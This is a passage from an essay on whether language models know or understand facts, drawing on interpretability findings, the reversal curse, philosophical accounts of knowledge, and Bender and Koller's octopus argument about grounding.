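Beckmann and Queloz raise the same worry about internal features in general, because any system that compresses its data efficiently will end up with internal quantities that correlate with whatever produced the data. They draw on recent philosophical work for a stricter standard, under which a feature represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour on that subject and the model's use of it explains why the model succeeds.

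The grouping of athletes by sport meets this standard better than the maps do. The attention head that reads sports in Pythia depends on a direction that basketball players share, and changing an athlete's vector using the map for "plays the sport of" changes GPT-J's answer. There is also evidence of broader categories. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for transport infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. They don't report the effect of changing that feature, but they do report the effect of changing one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

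### Three kinds of understanding

Whether any of this amounts to knowledge or understanding depends partly on what the words mean. Beckmann and Queloz start from a view common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model has it for O'Neal if "Shaq", his full name and a description of his career all activate one internal representation.
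- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such representations according to how things happen to be, for example O'Neal with basketball.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them.

A model's knowledge of athletes' sports can amount to state-of-the-world understanding at most, because no rule determines who plays what. One example of principled understanding is "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a method that also works on new ones. The network's internal structure usually becomes simpler when it switches. We would have no reason to expect this switch if the network were only tallying word sequences.

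A sceptic can reply that grokking in a small network is weak evidence about how a large model recalls O'Neal's sport. Beckmann and Queloz partly agree. They hold that one model can contain everything from memorised phrases and shallow rules of thumb to concepts and principles. They therefore think one has to ask which mechanism produced a given answer, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. On this account, a model could understand that O'Neal plays basketball but guess that an obscure player does.

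By their standard, the reversal curse also counts against a model. If understanding is a matter of connections, a link that works from Barrington to her film but not back is a poor one. So is a link to a sport that the model can name but can't use to work out the number of players. Niu and colleagues concluded more harshly that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The linear maps are some evidence against that, since GPT-J handles many athletes with one operation on internal vectors, whatever the tokens in their names. But the maps don't show that what GPT-J stores is as flexible as a person's knowledge.

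### The conditions for knowing a fact

Knowing a single fact requires less than understanding a subject. On the traditional analysis, a person knows that O'Neal plays basketball if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases in which all three conditions hold but the belief is true only by luck. Many later accounts therefore require that the person formed the belief reliably, or would have believed something different if the facts had been different.

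Of the conditions for knowledge, truth is easier to establish than belief, because a model's output can differ from the information inside it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", then began the sentence again for the model to complete. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time. But when they applied the linear map for each relation to the subject's vector, such as the map for capitals to the vector for "England", the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases. If the model believes anything here, it's unclear whether its output or the internal vector is the better guide to that belief.

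One response is to define belief by what it does. A belief that O'Neal plays basketball should show up under different wordings, in conclusions drawn from it and in answers to related questions. Calderon and colleagues apply a strict version of this idea to knowledge. They say a model encodes a fact if it can produce the fact in the original context, but knows the fact only if it answers four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning.

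The gap between encoding and recall was greatest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Rewording alone did not significantly change any model's scores. That is much better than BERT, though comparing overall scores could miss changes in individual answers.

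This definition is probably too strict for people. Someone who knows where Oasis played its first gig may be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, but few would conclude that the person never knew the fact. Berglund and colleagues point out that people also find it harder to recall sequences backwards, although they know of no human failure as total as the one in their experiment. A person can therefore know a fact without being able to recall it from every cue. But a model that can state a fact only in its original context is more like someone who has memorized a sentence.

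The condition about luck separates recall from guessing. A model that answers "basketball" because O'Neal's name looks American is right by luck, since it would have given the same answer if he had played baseball. A model that recalls the fact would probably then have answered "baseball", because the training text would have been different. GPT-3's answer about the city of Pierre is almost a Gettier case, since it was right only because of a passage about a basketball player called Pierre.

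Reliability is harder to assess because it depends on which process one counts. Recall of famous athletes' sports is very reliable, while a model's answers about athletes in general include many guesses. Known-name features separate recall from guessing only imperfectly, so a model could meet the condition for O'Neal and fail it for a player whose name appears in its training data only in lists. Some philosophers also require that a knower be able to give reasons. That condition is harder to meet, since a model that names the right sport usually can't identify the text it learned it from, though most people couldn't either.

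### Whether text gives any contact with the world

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn what the words refer to, a more fundamental objection than any these tests address. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to the messages of the two people stranded there. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can take one person's place in casual conversation. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered bears or sticks. On this view, a model can connect the word "basketball" to "hoop" and "court" without connecting any of these words to the things they refer to.

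The map of Middle-earth partly supports the sceptic. A system can extract a consistent geography from text about a fictional place, so a map inside a model doesn't prove that the model is connected to any real place.

One reply is that the texts about O'Neal, unlike those about Middle-earth, describe real events. People watched him play and wrote about it, others repeated what they wrote, and the model was trained on some of that text. If he had played another sport, the model's weights would be different. Most people who know that O'Neal played basketball also learned it from others, and someone who never saw a game can know it from a newspaper.

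The sceptic can answer that the newspaper reader has seen balls and courts and brings that experience to the word "basketball", while the model has only other words to draw on. This difference is real, but it concerns the concept of basketball more than the link between O'Neal and the sport. Someone who has read about cricket but never seen it can know that Sachin Tendulkar played it, even with a limited idea of the game.

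Many models no longer learn from text alone. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to pictures of the bridge as well as to its name in several languages. A sceptic may say that pictures are just more data, and that a system has to act in the world before its words can refer to anything. That position is coherent, but if photographs of a bridge are not enough contact with it, it is hard to explain how people can refer to the far side of the Moon, or to anyone who died before they were born, without appealing to the chain of pictures and reports that the model also depends on.
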